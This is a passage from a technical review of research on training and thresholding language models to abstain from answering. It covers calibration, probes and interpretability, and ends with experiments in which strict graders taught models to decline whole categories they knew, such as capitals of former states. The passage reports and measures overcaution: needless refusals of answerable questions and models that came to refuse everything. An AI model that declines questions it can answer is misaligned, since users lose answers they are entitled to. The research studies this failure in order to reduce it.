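In this experiment, *T* = 0.1 gave the best balance between correct and false refusals, but false refusals didn't fall below about 35% at any threshold. The researchers attribute this to refusals that the model had already learned from ordinary chat data and that don't depend on the new token. A test on safety prompts showed the same limit: with the refuse token blocked entirely, the model still refused 63.5% of the unsafe prompts, down from 90.5%, and 5.6% of the safe ones, down from 16.4%.

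The threshold is also hard to interpret as a probability. The refusal rate implied by the model's probabilities differed from the actual rate by an average of 27 percentage points, or 23 after a standard rescaling. An operator can't take *T* = 0.1 to mean "decline if there is a 10% chance that you should", so they have to find a useful value by trial and error.

For a developer concerned with hallucination, the main gap in these experiments is that they measure how often the model refuses but not whether its other answers are true. The contrast answers about past events came from a model instructed to make up information if necessary. Training on those examples teaches a model to attempt an answer, and may also teach it to invent one.

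### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

A method with a threshold can produce many different answer rates, but a model trained to abstain usually has only one, which makes the two hard to compare. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, so it answers 4.95% of all questions correctly and 0.05% wrongly. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, so it answers 72% of all questions correctly and 8% wrongly. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

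This example comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (a different team from R-Tuning's). They compare methods only at equal answer rates, and split the error rate into parts:

*r* = *r*<sub>0</sub>/*c* − *G*<sub>ans</sub> − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) · *G*<sub>dis</sub>

Here *c* is the answer rate, *r* is the share of given answers that are wrong, and *r*<sub>0</sub> is the share that were wrong when the original model answered everything. *G*<sub>ans</sub> measures how much the method improves the answers, and is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of answers given. *G*<sub>dis</sub> measures how well the method selects questions to decline, and is the share of declined questions that the original model had gotten wrong.

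The hypothetical model from the opening section got 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it declined 39 questions, including 30 of those 40. So *r*<sub>0</sub> is 0.40, *c* is 0.61, *G*<sub>ans</sub> is 0 and *G*<sub>dis</sub> is 30/39, which gives *r* = 0.16, or 10 wrong answers out of 61. If training had also corrected three of those ten answers, *r* would fall to 0.11, even though the model would decline the same questions.

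The researchers used this formula to find out why TruthRL, the three-valued reward of Wei and colleagues, reduces wrong answers. They compared it with selective answering, in which the original model answers every question and a separate score decides which answers to withhold. They adjusted the score's threshold until both methods answered the same share of questions, and averaged the results over three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

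| Source of the decision to decline | Declined questions that the original model had gotten wrong |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 59.5% |
| The model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy over ten sampled answers | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

With a good score, selective answering worked as well as TruthRL for choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL still gave fewer wrong answers because training had improved the answers themselves, with a net gain of about 5 right answers per 100 given. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model to abstain mainly improves how it answers.

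### Training for accuracy and choosing afterwards

If that is right, a developer could get the better answers from ordinary training and use a threshold to decide which ones to show. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". In the first stage, reinforcement learning gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. In the second, the trained model answers every question, each answer gets a score estimating whether it is right, and the user sees only answers that score above the threshold. The score that worked best overall came from a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last token of the answer.

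The next table gives the average share of shown answers that are wrong. In each row, the methods on the right have the same answer rate as the trained method on the left. UCPO, another form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the credit for abstaining as training proceeds.

| Method trained to abstain | Its wrong answers | Original model with a probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
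|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Even the original model with a threshold gave fewer wrong answers than models trained with R-Tuning or UCPO. The results against TruthRL were closer. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS with a probe did better in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. That average lead came entirely from Qwen3 8B, a model that reasons before it answers, where TAPS was 5 points better. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse.

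TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because one trained model can run at any answer rate. Retraining TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining moved its answer rate by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Wei and colleagues had changed the share of abstentions on CRAG from 15% to 34% with the same three rewards, so the reward isn't always a weak control, but every change to it requires another training run. A developer can also put a probe on top of TruthRL, and at low answer rates this combination sometimes did better than TAPS. But the probe can only make the model decline more often, because there is no answer to show once the model has said "I don't know".

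These comparisons probably favour TAPS because the researchers trained and tested on the same set of questions each time, and refitted the probe for each model and set. An and Xu found large differences between methods when they moved from the training set to new ones, and TAPS could also do worse on new sets. Refitting also matters after the first stage, because accuracy training often made Llama's own confidence signals less informative, and a probe trained on fresh labelled answers avoided most of the loss.

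### Limiting a model to permitted subjects

Sometimes the operator wants to list what the model may answer and have it decline the rest. A shop's assistant, for example, should not write computer code. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this "scoping" in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* and compare several ways to do it. The simplest is an instruction in the system prompt, the operator's standing text at the start of every conversation. Another is supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests to accept and reject. A third is "circuit breakers", which trains the model so that its activations on unwanted requests move away from their usual direction, disrupting the reply. A probe can also read the activations for each request and let the model answer only if the subject is permitted.

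The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. In each cell, the first figure is from an experiment that permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging the sentiment of a review. The second is from an experiment that permitted only mathematics and programming.

| Method | Permitted requests declined | Unwanted requests declined, kinds seen in training | Unwanted requests declined, new kinds |
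|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Fine-tuning almost never declined a permitted request, but it missed many unwanted requests of a new kind. Training on a wider variety of rejected requests made it much better at catching these. The probe recognised new kinds well but declined up to a fifth of the permitted requests. Yunis and colleagues used it as a yes-or-no classifier, but its output could serve as a score, and an operator who found a fifth too many could adjust the threshold. As with the gates on activations, this task of separating unwanted requests from permitted ones is easier than catching hallucinations.

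### Scoring whether a passage contains the answer

The score can also come from a model with unchanged weights. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) studied questions paired with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They made a vector **d** from examples of both kinds, as for steering, and scaled it to length 1. Unlike in steering, they left the activations **h** unchanged and computed the score **d** · **h**. The system abstains if the score is too low.

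On four such datasets, Qwen2.5 7B correctly judged whether the passage was sufficient 71% of the time when asked directly. The vector was right 82.5% of the time on the dataset it came from and 80.2% on another dataset. Training the model with LoRA to make the same judgment raised accuracy to 91% on the training dataset, but accuracy on the others was only 69%, below the 71% from asking directly. A second trained version, a small network that edits the activations, fell from 84% to 68%. The fixed vector has only a layer and a threshold to tune, which probably leaves less room to learn the quirks of one dataset.

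### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

Operators of commercial models often have no access to the weights or activations. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the payoffs in the prompt: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also instructs the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. With these payoffs, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 70%.

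The researchers tested three models on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and things. For the comparison in the last column, they ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and showed the same number of answers.

| Model | Answer rate with I-CALM | Wrong answers, plain prompt | Wrong answers, I-CALM | Wrong answers, threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
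| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 53.3% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 44.4% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The prompt helped all three models, but an ordinary threshold did better on GPT-5 mini. An instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, without any stated payoffs, had far less predictable effects and made Llama decline 99.8% of the questions.

The numbers in the prompt don't give precise control, though. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer a hundredfold, the share of wrong answers from GPT-5 mini stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to +40 reduced it to 28.5%. With that reward, the model would have scored best by never answering, yet it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have gotten right. Wording can matter as much as the numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence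 to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to pass on a question if their confidence was below a stated percentage. It worked for GPT-4o, but Google's Gemma 3 27B passed on fewer than 5% of the questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find wording that worked.

### Labelled questions and the quality of the score

A threshold saves retraining, but someone still has to set its value, which usually takes questions with known answers from each category. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a procedure for this. The operator runs the model on a calibration set of these questions and calculates the error rate among the answers that each possible threshold would let through. The procedure then adds a margin for chance to each error rate and picks the most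 permissive threshold that stays within the operator's target error rate.

Because of the margin, even a small category needs many labelled answers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers above a given cut are wrong, an operator needs at least 59 labelled answers above it, all correct, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. If any are wrong, the operator needs more, and an operator with ten categories has to meet this requirement for each one. If users later ask questions unlike those in the calibration set, the guarantee no longer applies.

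When Luo and colleagues moved their vector to a new dataset, they avoided using labels by setting the threshold at the median score, so the system always declined half of the questions. This works because exactly half of the questions in their datasets had no answer in the passage. If only 10 questions in 100 were unanswerable, the same threshold would decline 50, at least 40 of them unnecessarily.

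Labels can't make up for a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If both score equally high, a stricter threshold removes them in the same proportion, so the operator loses answers without making the rest more accurate. Semantic entropy has this weakness when a model repeats the same mistake every time.

A score can also detect one kind of failure well and miss another. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. It sets limits of 15% on the rate of answering unanswerable questions and 50% on the rate of wrong answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a single threshold on confidence could keep only 31% of the correct answers within both limits. Separate thresholds for answerability and confidence kept 75%. A learned combination of the two scores kept 81%, but the operator could no longer tell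 how much of the remaining risk came from each kind of failure.

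## Whether a model can tell which questions it will get wrong

All four approaches depend on some detectable difference between the questions a model should decline and the ones it should answer. R-Tuning carries over to new questions only if the questions a model gets wrong have something in common. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to abstain on questions it has answered wrong, but this helps with new questions only if they produce similar activations in the model. Gates and thresholds are useless if right and wrong answers get the same scores. A question's wording can show which category it belongs to, but to keep the right answers within that category, the developer also needs some sign of what the model knows.

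### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Much of the evidence for such a sign concerns names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on one group of names but not the other. To find features that worked across all four subjects, they ranked each one by how well it separated the two groups in its worst subject.

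The best features worked for all four and lay in the middle layers. One was active on Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another, the unknown-name feature, on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was strong, at about twice the size of the activations.

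A model can recognise a name and still get the answer wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that separate right from wrong answers among the questions a model did answer. The best feature they found in another small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

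Experiments at Anthropic in 2025 suggest how one chat model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses such features. It seems to decline questions by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while features for familiar names and subjects suppress them. Haiku therefore answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

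This mechanism also explains how a half-familiar name can produce a hallucination. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. But when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-name features, which suppressed the tendency to decline, so Haiku gave a plausible paper from his field even though it could not recall one of his. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-name features, Haiku declined.

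These case studies cover only a few prompts, and the account is incomplete. For instance, switching on the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. But the Karpathy example suggests that it may be harder to stop a model from crediting researchers with papers they didn't write when the researchers are prominent.

### Signs of failure before the answer

The signal extends beyond names. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded six models' activations at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything. They then made a direction the same way one makes a steering vector, by comparing the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly with those for questions it got wrong. A new question's score is the position of its activations along this direction.

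A direction in the activations found using TriviaQA also predicted whether the models would correctly answer questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums, and it did so better than the models' stated confidence. About 160 labelled questions were enough to find a usable direction. A classifier that saw only the text of the question did slightly better on TriviaQA but much worse on the other question sets, so the activations contain information about the model that the wording does not. The signal was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested. The direction did not transfer to grade-school word problems, where no method predicted success well.

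Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some of the models occasionally answered "I don't know" without being told to, mostly on questions whose scores predicted failure. The information behind those scores therefore already seems to influence when the models abstain, though evidently not enough to prevent most wrong answers.

### Why models answer anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a paper from September, propose that the parts of a model that favour abstaining act too late and too weakly. Their measure uses the scores that the model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

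Δ(*x*) = max<sub>*t* ∈ *C*</sub> *z*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) − max<sub>*t* ∈ *A*</sub> *z*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*)

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) is the score of token *t* after question *x*. *A* contains tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know", and *C* contains all other tokens. If the highest-scoring token in *C* scores 12 and the highest-scoring token in *A* scores 9, Δ is 3 and the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched the models' eventual choice to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

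The researchers tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions have no known answer, some come with a passage that lacks the answer, and some need several documents, one of which is missing. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models leaned towards answering these even though their activations contained information that should have counted against it.

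Each layer adds to the activations, which allowed the researchers to treat Δ as a sum of contributions. The contributors are attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. To find the ones that matter, they gave every part a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) and left the model's weights alone:

1. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
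2. Starting from the result, they trained again while pushing every gate towards 1. They labelled the parts whose gates stayed shut "abstention-promoting".
3. They repeated the second step while pushing every gate towards 0. They labelled the parts whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting".

The labelled parts make up the circuit, which contained about 5% of a typical model's parts. Parts that promoted commitment were more common in the earlier layers. Even on questions that a model eventually declined, the sum kept growing in favour of an answer through about the first 80% of the layers, then fell.

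Strengthening the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised needless abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even after a thousandfold increase, the model still answered some unanswerable questions. Strengthening the commitment-promoting parts tenfold nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions. The labels for the two groups are approximate, because removing parts from either group mostly turned abstentions into answers.

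Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide from the circuit's contributions whether to answer. It was right on 81.4% of the questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ. The same kind of network did no better than Δ when it used randomly chosen parts outside the circuit. Most of the gain came from reducing needless abstention, which fell to 12.7%. The published accuracies imply that the rate of answering unanswerable questions fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%. HaMI, an earlier detector that uses whole activations, reached 79%, so the circuit is more useful as an explanation than as a way to improve detection. The network also outperformed Δ on two unseen sets of questions and in models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

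These findings all concern questions the model has no way to answer. The researchers did not study wrong answers to ordinary, answerable questions, which are what developers usually mean by hallucination.

### Wrong answers that look like right ones

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not its answer is true. A model that has never seen the name Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", and it may complete the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears with Chicago in many texts, so the model is using something it learned. The researchers call errors like "Portland" unassociated hallucinations and errors like "Chicago" associated hallucinations.

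They separated the two by blocking attention:

1. Give the model the sentence and record the probability of every possible next token, *P*.
2. Run it again with attention to the subject's name blocked, so that the later tokens cannot draw on the name, and record the new probabilities, *Q*.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two. With *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, this is ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*). It is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and grows as the probabilities move apart.
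4. Compare the result with the average for correct answers. A wrong answer above that average counts as associated, and one below it as unassociated.

Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of 12,293 sentences correctly. Of its 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated. That share varied with how well known the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of all completions were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so almost a third of the errors were associated.

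The researchers then trained or applied five detectors, each on an equal mix of right answers and one kind of error. The table gives their AUROC.

| What the detector uses | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Llama 3 8B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
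| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Suppose the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold to catch 80% of the wrong answers. The threshold would also block about 11% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.93, and about 56% at 0.69.

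A good overall score can hide this weakness. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would score about 0.89 on Llama's natural mix of errors, because most of them are unassociated. A detector could therefore achieve the encouraging results seen on TriviaQA and lists of cities while being almost unable to detect errors like the one about Obama's birthplace.

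Cheang and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the subject's name contributes to the activations at the last token. When it contributes little, those activations mostly reflect the form of the sentence, so unassociated errors cluster together and a classifier can learn to detect them. When it contributes a lot, the activations vary from subject to subject, for both right answers and associated errors.

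Fine-tuning had the same problem. The researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. It then declined 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones, which made it no more likely to decline an associated error than a question it had previously got right (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead evidently did not solve the problem, at least at this scale. A second model, trained on 1,000 of them, declined 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

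Part of the overlap comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if it relied on the name more than the average right answer does, which makes these errors resemble right answers. But associated errors and right answers also responded similarly when the researchers changed the activations at the name or at the last token, neither of which they had used for sorting. An AUROC of 0.69 is better than guessing, so the activations do contain some information about these errors. A more serious limit is that the experiments cover two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that complete short sentences without reasoning first.

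### Errors despite knowing the answer

A model can also answer wrongly when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put each question six times to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took six right answers to mean that the model had the knowledge, and six wrong answers to mean that it lacked it. They then used different prompts to re-ask the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times, and the models got 4% to 14% of them wrong, depending on the model, questions and prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

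The researchers tested the division by steering each model away from wrong answers and towards right ones, which should help only if the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer and 5% to 7% of those they made because they didn't know it. This supports the division, but steering failed to correct about four fifths of even the first kind of error.

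For these errors, "I don't know" is a poor target. The model could have answered, so abstaining avoids a wrong answer but also gives up a right one that a different prompt might have produced. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur under every phrasing.

Models can also be highly confident in a wrong answer when they know the right one. For each model, Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge were above this threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on average but poorly on these errors. Probes on the activations did better, which suggests that activations can be used to detect some confident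 errors that can't be detected from the model's output.

The two tests can classify the same error differently. If a model answers "Chicago" all six times when asked where Obama was born, Simhi's test classifies the model as lacking that knowledge, while Cheang's blocking test may classify the error as associated. A developer therefore needs both tests to know whether the model has the right answer and whether a misleading one is keeping the model from giving it.

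### Easy and hard categories

Together, the experiments suggest that the chance of controlling a model's answers in a category depends less on the category's topic than on how familiar its subjects are. The examples in this table are illustrations, and the last column is an inference from the results above.

| Questions about | Example | Prospects for selective abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Invented subjects | Who wrote a paper whose title is made up? | Good: the model has no associations with the subject |
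| Obscure real subjects | Where was a minor local politician born? | Good in most cases, because few errors are associated |
| Half-familiar subjects | Which papers did a well-known researcher write? | Uncertain: the name can switch off the tendency to decline |
| Common misconceptions about famous subjects | In which city was Barack Obama born? | Poor: the activations resemble those for a right answer |

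Most methods will therefore look better on a test of obscure subjects than on a test of misconceptions. Users probably ask more about famous subjects than obscure ones, so misconceptions may also matter more than their share of a test suggests. For misconceptions, Cheang and colleagues recommend evidence from outside the model, such as a search tool or a fact-checker.

It is less clear how reliable the signal is in larger models. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors and found that some popular tests exaggerate how well detectors work. Four of the six test sets put both a right and a wrong answer in the prompt, and on one of these a program that only compared the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. On a set of freely written answers, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, and the probes kept working across 12 models of up to 72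 billion parameters. But on RAGTruth, where answers have to stay faithful to source passages, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to chance, so a larger model evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will work.

Reasoning may change the signal as well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe that predicted whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would answer correctly, before it answered, had an AUROC of only 0.64 when the model reasoned at length. A small neural network reached 0.76, but it did worse than the linear probe on a related task.

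An experiment to settle the question would apply Cheang's division to current large models, roughly as follows:

1. Choose several sizes from one family of models, up to the largest, and include models that reason before they answer. Blocking attention requires access to the weights, so only the developers of closed models could include those.
2. Write questions in pairs about the same famous people, so that a strong association gives the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other. Add questions about obscure and invented people in the same wording.
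3. Ask each question many times in different phrasings, and sort the errors both by their reliance on the name and by whether the model ever gives the right answer.
4. Train probes on some people and facts and test them on others. Compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the text, because only an advantage over that classifier is evidence that the model's activations reveal what it knows.
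5. Train the models to abstain, and measure how often they decline each kind of error and how often they decline right answers about the same people.

If the probes' AUROC on associated errors rose with model size to about 0.9, and the trained models withheld those wrong answers far more often than right answers about the same people, the poor results so far would be a limitation of small models. If the AUROC stayed below 0.7, stricter thresholds and more examples of abstention would mostly make the models withhold right answers, and developers would have to check answers about famous subjects against outside sources.

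## Whether training covers the chosen category and stops at its edge

Suppose a developer trains a model to say "I don't know" about drug doses it hasn't learned. The model will still invent doses for drugs missing from the training set if the training generalizes too little, and it may decline to say what aspirin is for if the training generalizes too much. Yunis and colleagues saw the first failure when their fine-tuned model missed many unwanted requests of new kinds, and Jain and colleagues saw the second when a model they trained without contrast examples started to decline ordinary trivia questions.

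### How a model gave up the capitals of former states

A few examples can also be enough to make a model decline almost an entire category, even if nobody intends it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each run used 750 questions. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half.

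In many runs, the grader was a judge, a second language model that is given the question and the answer, but no answer key, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5 9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained with it answered almost everything. To teach abstention, the researchers raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the answers, which for Llama meant a threshold of about 0.98. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

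One set of training questions, from PopQA, included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, the researchers asked for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones, none of them in the training set. Before training, Llama had known 187 of the former-state capitals and all of the present-day ones. It now declined 98% of the questions about those 187, including the capitals of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, but only 1% of the questions about present-day capitals. Training with three other equally strict judges had much the same effect on Llama. Qwen declined between 53% and 82% of the questions about former-state capitals it had known, depending on the judge.

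A strict grader makes a model more cautious about everything, so some of this loss would have occurred regardless of which answers the judges rejected. To estimate how much, Yue and Vance trained models with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, until the models abstained as often as the models trained on the judges' grades. Llama then declined about 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. The rest of the loss depended on which answers the judges had rejected.

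### Changing twelve verdicts

The researchers then tested whether the 12 answers were responsible. They replaced the judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from one of the judges, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. They did this with a strict list and, for Llama, also with a lenient one that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. The table shows the share of known capitals of former states that the trained models declined to give.

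| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader | Llama, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each figure is an average of two or three runs, and the runs varied. With none of the 12 rejected, one Llama run with the strict grader declined 9% of the capitals and the other declined 54%. But for both models, every run with all 12 rejected declined more capitals than any run with none rejected. The result with the lenient grader is more striking, because those Llama models declined only 6% to 8% of the other PopQA test questions. Verdicts on 12 of the 750 training questions, or 1.6%, were enough to make a model stop answering one category while it still answered nearly everything else.

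The trained models also separated former states from present-day ones more sharply than the judges had. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained with it declined 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. A more lenient version of the same judge still rejected 44% of the former-state answers, but the models trained with it declined only 7% of the former-state questions. Yue and Vance found that expected reward alone did not explain the differences between judges. A model that treats all former states alike earns more by declining every question about them if the judge rejects over half of the answers, and by answering every one otherwise. Yet four rejections out of 12 were enough to make Llama decline 85% of them.

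Training made the models decline to name capitals that they mostly still knew. When the researchers blocked the tokens that begin "I don't know" and similar phrases, the models trained by the four strict judges had to answer. Llama was then right on about 95% of the capitals it had declined, and Qwen on 90%. These refusals prevented hardly any hallucinations, because nearly all of them withheld a right answer.

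After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama seems to have kept giving the capitals of familiar countries but stopped giving most others, so testing it only on countries, as in the test of 335 states, puts the edge of the category slightly in the wrong place. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers asked about present-day places that were mostly little known. Llama declined to give 80% of the capitals it had known in that version, compared with 63% after equally strict random rejections and 11% after training with the answer key.

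### A loss that averages hide

Out of every 100 new questions, models trained by strict judges declined 25.5 whose answers they had known, and models trained with equally strict random rejections declined 26.6. The judges had moved refusals from some kinds of question to others without adding any. A developer who monitored accuracy and the abstention rate would have missed the loss, which appears only in separate refusal counts for each kind of question.

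Using several judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same answers. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When the researchers made a five-judge majority vote just as strict, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. The resulting Llama models declined to name 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, and the Qwen models declined to name 85%.

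The judges also rejected answers especially often when the question asked which country a place is in. Yue and Vance tested the trained models on 2,569 new PopQA questions. Among those that the untrained Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 attempts, models trained with the strict judges declined 83% of the country questions, compared with 42% for models trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

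Even an answer key can do this kind of damage. On Natural Questions, the researchers' key rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers, largely because those answers didn't match its short reference strings. These errors were spread over all kinds of question, so the models came to decline questions in general rather than a single category. Llama declined 70% of all new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended in a model that said "I don't know" to everything. Those four models had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they got 4% right, compared with 26% before training.

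Yue and Vance recommend looking for the problem before training. A developer can take the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, have the judge score them, and count the rejections for each kind of question. This requires no answer key, but the developer must sort the questions into the right kinds. Among ten kinds of PopQA question, the judges rejected Llama's confident answers about capitals least often, because most of the capitals in the training set belonged to familiar countries. On the new questions, capitals then showed the largest loss beyond what random rejections caused. A developer would have seen the warning only by counting questions about former states separately from other questions about capitals.

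### The model's own majority vote as grader

If a judge can pass on its errors about a category, a developer might prefer a grader with no opinions about categories. Yue and Vance built one from the model itself:

1. Before training, the model answers each training question 32 times.
2. If at least 20 of the answers agree, that answer becomes the key for the question.
3. If fewer agree, the question has no key and only "I don't know" earns a reward.
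4. Training then proceeds as it would with an ordinary answer key.

The researchers compared the vote with a real answer key on both models and three question sets. They scored new questions on a scale where 100 means every answer is right and "I don't know" counts as half a right answer. The vote did only 0.2 points worse on average, and the models trained with it declined to give about one in ten of the capitals of former states that they had known.

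It works because the extra information in the answer key barely helped the models on new questions. Models trained with the key chose which questions to decline no better than the untrained model did when it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. The graders' knowledge of individual answers improved about one new answer in a hundred. The main benefit of training was therefore speed, because the trained model needed only one answer to do what the untrained model did with 32.

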